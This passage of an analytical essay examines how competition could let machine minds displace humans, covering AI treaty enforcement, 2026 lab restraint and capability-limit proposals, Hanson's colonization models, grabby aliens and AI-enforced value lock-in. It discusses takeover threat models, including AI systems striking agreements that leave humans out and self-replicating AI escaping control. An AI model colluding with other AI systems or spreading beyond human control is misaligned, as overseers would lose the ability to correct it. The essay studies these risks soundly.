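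One remedy is for each country to deposit money that it loses if it breaks the agreement. The deposit would have to be enormous, because a country that could enlarge its economy by a fifth before anyone caught it wouldn't worry about losing a few billion dollars. Somebody neutral would also have to hold the money. Another remedy is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, machines that enforce an agreement without waiting for orders. Each side would then have to trust that the other hadn't hidden anything in the design, which is the problem the programming contest exposed.

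Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could prove that they will keep a promise by showing each other their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because a large neural network may understand its own inner workings no better than a person understands their own brain. And even if AI systems did learn to make perfect agreements with one another, nothing guarantees that humans would be included.

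Shared preferences would reduce the need for enforcement. As people get richer, each additional dollar usually matters less to them, which gives them less reason to fight. Suppose a ruler could start a war that would either double her wealth or cost her nine-tenths of it. If she valued every dollar equally, she would fight whenever her chance of winning was above 47 percent. If her satisfaction rose with the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption in economics, she would fight only if her chance was above 77 percent.

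Machine minds might be harder to satisfy than people. Hanson expected selection among emulations to favour minds that, over the long run, value each extra unit of wealth as much as the last until they own nearly everything. A world run by such minds would be much harder to keep at peace than one run by easily satisfied people.

People's moral views might also converge. Many political disputes are partly about facts, such as whether a policy reduces poverty, and better research could settle some of them. If there are objective moral truths, people may discover them as they discovered the laws of physics. Even if there aren't, people who thought long enough about their values might come to hold similar ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares the search for an excellent future to the invention of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft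 are common because engineers were trying to build them. However, engineers could try again after they failed, and people who lose a competition with machines may not be able to.

### Competing now and keeping values for later

Some values that give no competitive advantage might survive competition, even without an agreement. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with first making this argument and Paul Christiano with developing it. A group that wants to fill the distant future with happy people has good reason to gather resources now, defend itself and use the resources later. So does a group that wants only more copies of itself. As long as both plan ahead, they behave the same way, and selection can't favour one over the other.

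Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) quotes Christiano as adding that selection favours patience. Suppose that investments return 10 percent a year, and that patient people reinvest nine-tenths of the return while everyone else reinvests half. If patient people start with 5 percent of all wealth, they would own half after 79 years and nearly 99 percent after 200.

Tomasik accepts that this could preserve some altruism but doubts that altruists would come to dominate. Companies, armies and rich families also plan ahead, and some of them will invest in advanced AI and try to influence its values. A selfish person who expected to live for a billion years would care about the distant future as much as any altruist. If a fifth of the patient people in the example were altruists, their share of all wealth would rise from 1 percent to nearly 20 percent and then stop rising, leaving the rest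 to people with other aims.

Much of today's kindness comes from feeling rather than long-term planning, and Tomasik expects competition to remove a good deal of it. What remains might change even without competition, since, as he points out, human values have shifted considerably in periods when natural selection hardly affected them.

Assadi suggests that AI could keep values stable. An AI system doesn't have to age or die, it can correct errors in its stored data, and its owners can restore an earlier version if its goals drift. A group willing to wait could entrust its values to such a system, provided it had managed to give the system the right ones.

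The strategy could also fail because a group that postpones its music and friendships until it is safe may never become safe. Bostrom describes minds that survive only by suppressing such inclinations forever, which in practice amounts to losing them. Postponement therefore works only if competition eventually ends, either because the survivors reach a lasting settlement or because defence becomes strong enough for them to relax. Postponing these things does not itself end the competition, even if it preserves values in the meantime. The expansion of civilizations into space might end it, though it would also create new contests.

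### Attempts in 2026

AI developers have tried restraint both alone and together. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development. Bostrom's argument would lead one to expect this from a company whose rivals had made no such promise.

Yet in November Anthropic chose to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay and called for a "speed limit" on AI development. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

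At the growth rates in the defection example, a country that waited six weeks would fall about 5 percent behind, and one that waited 14 days would fall less than 2 percent behind. Companies in a close race may lose more. Competitors can evidently exercise some restraint, but these delays are too short to keep machines from taking over any particular kind of work.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a common standard. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, AI labs would agree on these limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities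 improved.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that moves can still slow a company down if someone outside the company decides when it moves. But the criticism is fair if each lab judges its own safeguards, because the lab with the lowest standards will move first.

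The proposal also needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's figures and an offer to work together, but he argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes models capable. Labs that had to stop improving at prediction could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Competition would then continue in whatever the agreement didn't measure, as it does in Ely and Szentes's market.

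Governments have more power to enforce limits. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month also called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards covering a system's whole life. The American case shows that a government can quickly stop a leading developer. But each country is regulating its own companies and neither has promised the other anything, so either can relax its rules if it fears falling behind.

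Müller and colleagues propose a ban on releasing AI systems that replicate themselves. This ban may be easier to agree on, because defectors would gain less. A company that wants a million copies of its model can make them itself and has little to gain from a model that spreads without permission. Enforcing the ban would be harder than agreeing on it, because one careless or malicious person could release such a system and might be impossible to identify.

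### The price of control

A world government strong enough to stop competition everywhere would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, because the durability it needed to hold off selection would also make it hard to remove. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state might be far more stable than any past dictatorship. Its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with, and no rival to overtake them if their economy stagnated. They could forbid all change, which is an easier rule to follow than forbidding only the changes that threaten them. Bostrom also acknowledges that a singleton would raise the risk of permanent oppression.

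Well-meaning rulers could do lasting harm too. A world government founded in 1700 might have protected slavery as part of the natural order. Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow experiments and step in only when something threatened its basic rules. Its founders would still have to choose those rules, and they might not recognise their mistakes. Competition among states is wasteful and dangerous, but it has sometimes let people see that a neighbour's way of life was better.

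In 1994, Hanson objected to even trying to hold emulations back. He argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulations until some country allowed them. Even a world government might miss people who copied themselves in secret and hid the evidence with cryptography.

Delay could also make the change more abrupt. If the price of computing halves every two years and a ban fails after 20 years, the same money will buy about a thousand times as many copies as when the ban began. The first few people scanned could fill most jobs before anyone else had a chance to compete. Hanson feared that such a sudden change would increase both inequality and the risk of war.

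This is a good argument against banning only the last step while everything leading up to it improves. It is weaker against an agreement that also limits the supply of chips. It is weaker still for trained AI, because developers might learn how to control it if they had a few more years. Hanson's emulations start out with human values, so he had less reason to want the extra time.

He recommended that governments accept emulations, or at worst tax them and give the money to people who lost their wages. The tax would slow the growth of total wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than without emulations, so in principle almost everyone could end up better off. He admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains. The tax would also look odd, because it would take money from billions of poor copies and give it to comparatively rich humans.

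A modest tax is much easier to sustain under competition than a ban on machine workers. A country that bans them gives up nearly all the growth they bring, whereas one that uses them could soon support its whole population on a percent or two of its output. Such a country wouldn't need a world government to protect its people's incomes. But the tax wouldn't keep people in charge, and they would still need enough power to keep it in place.

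## Whether the argument holds for every civilization

If competition favours machine minds on Earth, it may favour them on every planet where a civilization builds computers. Whether it does depends on which of the argument's premises follow from physics and logic, and which only reflect how humans happen to live.

### General and local premises

Scarcity seems to apply to every civilization. A population that doubled every century would grow 10<sup>30</sup>-fold in 10,000 years, and by then even ships moving at the speed of light would have reached only part of one galaxy. Selection seems to apply widely too, since it happens in any population that meets Lewontin's conditions.

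The premises about rivalry and wages are less secure. Humans invented computers while divided into rival states, but another species might have united first. Tomasik mentions ant supercolonies whose workers help any queen, including unrelated ones. Intelligent creatures descended from such animals might have no rivals. In Hanson's economy of emulations, wages fall to the cost of hardware, but these creatures might not pay wages at all. Machines could still take over their work if whoever assigned the tasks got better results from machines.

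Computers can copy data anywhere, but how much a civilization gains from this depends on what its biology can already do. Human nerves carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, and an expert's skills die with her. A species that could pass its knowledge directly to its young would gain less from machines.

Earth is the only civilization anyone has observed, and displacement hasn't happened here so far. Earth's example can't show how common computers are, because only a civilization that had them would be worrying about machine minds. It is slightly better evidence of how common rival states are, since a united species could have the same worry. If one theory implies that 90 percent of civilizations with computers have rival states and another implies 9 percent, Earth's example favours the first by ten to one. That isn't much when nobody knows how plausible either theory was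 to begin with.

### The cosmic commons

Even a united species might become divided again once it settled other stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards new oases. He assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that an unclaimed oasis goes to whoever lands first.

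If x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time between their landings, a line of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T. The frontier belongs to whichever colonists advance fastest without dying out, so selection favours the strategy that solves this problem:

maximise x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

Hanson shows that at a stable frontier, each colony launches just enough seeds for one to survive on average. A colony that could expect two successors could have launched fewer seeds sooner, and its descendants would have pulled ahead.

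In a hypothetical example, stars are 10 light years apart, seeds travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and half of them fail on the way. A colony can build two seeds after 50 years, and its resources double every 25 years.

| What each colony does | Time spent at each star | Average speed, as a share of lightspeed | Distance after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until it can build eight seeds | 100 years | 5.0% | 50,000 light years |
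| Spends half its resources on other things and builds two seeds | 75 years | 5.7% | 57,000 light years |
| Builds two seeds and leaves | 50 years | 6.7% | 67,000 light years |

The colonists in the top row have the most surviving seeds, but they keep arriving at stars that others have already taken. Those in the middle row might be spending the other half on music or caring for the old. Even if all the original settlers wanted to live like that, any descendants who stopped would take over the frontier.

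Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The waste could be greatest near the speed of light. A probe travelling at 99.9 percent of lightspeed needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99 percent and is less than 1 percent faster, but the extra speed could be worth the energy if the first to arrive takes everything. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns of such a race, but says it is unclear how much of a star's energy colonists could use this way.

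Selection needs many generations to replace biological minds with machine ones. *Space races* points out that colonists in Hanson's model settle in short steps, whereas long-range colonization would involve few generations. A wave crossing 100,000 light years passes through 10,000 generations of colonies if each step is 10 light years, but only ten if each step is 10,000 light years. Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

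Hanson also admits that the model largely ignores slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might live on what the leaders left behind. A wave that started from the same place and traveled at 79 percent of the leaders' speed would reach about half the volume they did. Slower colonists with different values could therefore survive across a very large region.

### Why machines would lead

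Hanson's colonists could be biological, but machines would have large advantages. Ivliev (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a biological colony has to bring life support, medicine, heavy shielding and a working society. Machine seeds can be small and lie dormant for ages, and many can fail without much loss. Ivliev calculates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 percent of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. A 10,000-tonne ship with people aboard would need a million times as much, or about 40 percent of the electricity the world generates in a year.

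Durability matters even more than weight. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey and the risk per kilometre is constant, halving that risk raises the survival rate to one in a million. Engineers can redesign a machine to resist radiation much more easily than they can redesign a body.

Machines can also settle in more places. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that variation in habitability between worlds could leave gaps in a biological settlement but would probably matter less to machines.

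At such a frontier, biological minds would lose the chance to control new places. People on the home planet could go on living as before unless the machines came back for its resources. Ivliev suggests that machines might also carry genomes and embryos to other stars. But a colony that stopped to raise children would fall behind one that didn't, as in the middle row of the table.

### Grabby civilizations

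In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues estimate how common expanding civilizations are. They call a civilization "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and lasts until another displaces it. Any civilization that arose inside those regions would not see the empty universe that we see. They argue that species and cultures on Earth have tended to expand into unoccupied territory whatever their members' motives, and that even a few expanding civilizations could transform the universe.

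The model's three parameters are how fast grabby civilizations spread, how often they appear, and a number n based on the "hard steps" in the evolution of advanced life. A hard step is one that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life has to pass n of them, its chance of passing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. With n at 6, the model's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life.

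Some small stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support life, nearly all advanced life should appear much later than now, which makes humanity look surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon have filled the universe, so anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must have arisen before then.

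Hanson and colleagues treat our current date as typical of the dates when grabby civilizations begin, and use it to estimate how often they appear. They argue that it is a valid data point even if humans never expand, just as a person can judge a planet's gravity from how high she thinks she could jump. They estimate how fast these civilizations expand from the fact that astronomers see none, since slowly growing regions would cover large patches of our sky. If the regions grow at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light, a civilization like ours is more likely to see none than to see one, because many of those it might have seen would already have reached it. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky very poorly, and Hanson and colleagues estimate that the speed is more than half that of light. Their model implies that grabby civilizations already control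 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

These estimates are precise, but they rest on only the date humanity appeared and the absence of visible alien civilizations. Life around small stars may be impossible, in which case humanity isn't very early. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps model in 2025, and without hard steps much of the puzzle of humanity's earliness disappears. The grabby civilizations model also doesn't specify whether those civilizations are biological or machine. It supports the idea that expansion is widespread, but the claim that machines do the expanding rests on arguments like Ivliev's.

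### How long coordination can last

A civilization could prevent a race for the frontier by keeping all its colonists under common rules, perhaps those of a singleton. If this coordination has a 0.01 percent chance of failing each year, the probability that it lasts 100,000 years is 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 0.005 percent. In that time, a wave of colonists moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross only a tenth of our galaxy.

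A civilization with more colonies is more likely to lose control of one. Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a single group that broke away and kept expanding could undo every success at control elsewhere. If 1,000 colonies each had an independent 0.01 percent chance of breaking away per year, the first would do so after about ten years on average. Hanson thinks a strong world government might therefore ban settlement of stars beyond some manageable distance.

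But the risk could fall over time. If it started at 0.01 percent a year and steadily halved every 10,000 years, coordination would have a 24 percent chance of lasting forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could make the risk fall like this. Like Assadi, they point out that AI systems needn't age or die. They add that these systems could store detailed values, or even whole minds, in many places at once.

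Error correction would keep the copies identical. If a stored bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping between checks, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. With nine copies, it is wrong about once in 80 million checks.

An AI can also change its values while learning, even if its hardware makes no mistakes. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting copies of the original system to judge difficult new questions, giving them the evidence in different orders and comparing their answers. An institution that feared change enough could even halt research in philosophy. They are less sure about preventing changes in values than about storing information, but think an institution could probably keep its values for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, provided that people first learn to align AI and no rival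 can challenge the institution.

If every colony held exactly the same values, selection could not act on those values, because there would be no variation, which is Lewontin's first condition. But exact copying also perfects inheritance, his second condition. If two groups with different values left to settle other stars, error correction would preserve the difference between them, and the faster group would keep its advantage in every generation. Exact copying therefore prevents an evolutionary future only if the colonists agree on values before they leave or some authority controls who may go.

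*A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes such an authority. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI, or "nightwatchman", strong enough to overrule the colony the probe founded. It would stop colonists from seizing others' property, wasting resources in a race or launching probes without a nightwatchman. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but a variety of designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. The proposal would protect people from competition by putting machines permanently in charge of enforcing the rules, so people would keep control only if the machines did what their designers intended.

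### Distance and meetings

Distance might protect colonies even without a common authority. A fleet travelling 1,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to arrive. Light from its launch would arrive after 1,000 years, giving the defenders up to 9,000 years to prepare. At 99 percent of the speed of light, they would have only about ten years. Distance therefore gives less protection against the fast ships that would win a race for the frontier.

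Writers disagree about how safe a settled universe would be. Torres, in Nautilus, argues that colonizing it could make human annihilation more likely, while *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. The expansion of the universe will eventually help defenders, because in tens of billions of years, as Assadi notes, it will carry groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. By then, though, the competition to settle new territory will have determined whose values prevail in each group.

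Even strong defences wouldn't prevent every harm. Forethought mentions the possibility that a reckless civilization could trigger a collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, though physics may not allow this.

A civilization that solved its own coordination problem could face the same problem again when it met another. Assadi credits this point to Finnveden and sets it aside to limit the paper's scope, but it is a serious gap in any claim that a singleton could end competition permanently. A civilization that had banned expansion might control one planetary system when it met a neighbour that controlled a million galaxies. Two civilizations might also settle on a peaceful border, since both could have reached the limits of technology and would have little to gain from war. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about which would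 happen.

### The silent sky

Searches for signs of other civilizations have found nothing definite. Several very different histories would produce this result.

| What happened elsewhere | What became of biological minds | What people on Earth would see |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations never arose | They never existed | Nothing |
| Civilizations stayed at home | They may still be in charge | Probably nothing |
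| Quiet machines replaced their makers | They lost control or died out | Probably nothing |
| Machines are spreading at nearly the speed of light | They fell behind or died out | Nothing until shortly before the machines arrived |
| A wave of colonists passed by long ago | Unknown | Very little nearby, perhaps some debris |

We can't tell from the silence which of these is true, since all of them predict it. *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) treats how many civilizations exist as a separate question from whether they can contact one another and whether we could detect them from Earth. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that machine civilizations might change their technology so quickly that our instruments could detect them only briefly. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests instead that technology runs into mundane limits and never becomes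 very visible.

Silence does count against machines that spread aggressively and reach everything. In Kipping's model, self-spreading machines appear at random in galaxies and make every region they reach unable to produce observers like us. The fraction of galaxies they have reached is

f = 1 − e<sup>−X</sup>

where X is the expected number of times that such machines would have arisen in a typical galaxy or reached it from elsewhere. When X is 0.69, they have reached half of all galaxies, and when X is 7, more than 99.9 percent. At a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies is enough to reach half of them by today. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion is enough, because a wave ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume.

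Our existence shows that no wave of machines has come through here, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the universe, because people can only find themselves in a region that the machines haven't reached. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that most of the universe could therefore be full of machines while our surroundings are empty, and that a search of distant galaxies could test this.

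Some writers infer too much from the fact that we haven't seen any alien machines. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) concludes that machines probably don't become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the galaxy. But a machine may not need consciousness to build probes, and we would also see no machines if nobody had ever built any. Ivliev expects machine expansion to be quiet, yet treats the lack of known probes as evidence that no old civilization with self-sustaining space industry arose within reach of us. That inference is weak until someone has thoroughly searched the solar system for small, inactive objects.

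Displacement alone also cannot explain the silence, because machines that replaced their makers could spread at least as easily as the makers could. As Ivliev recounts, Michael Garrett has proposed that rapid AI development may destroy civilizations before they settle other planets. For that to explain the silence, the machines would also have to perish or stay at home in nearly every case, since a single exception might fill a galaxy. Finding an old probe in the solar system would show that machines had crossed between stars, but it might not reveal whether their makers were still alive.
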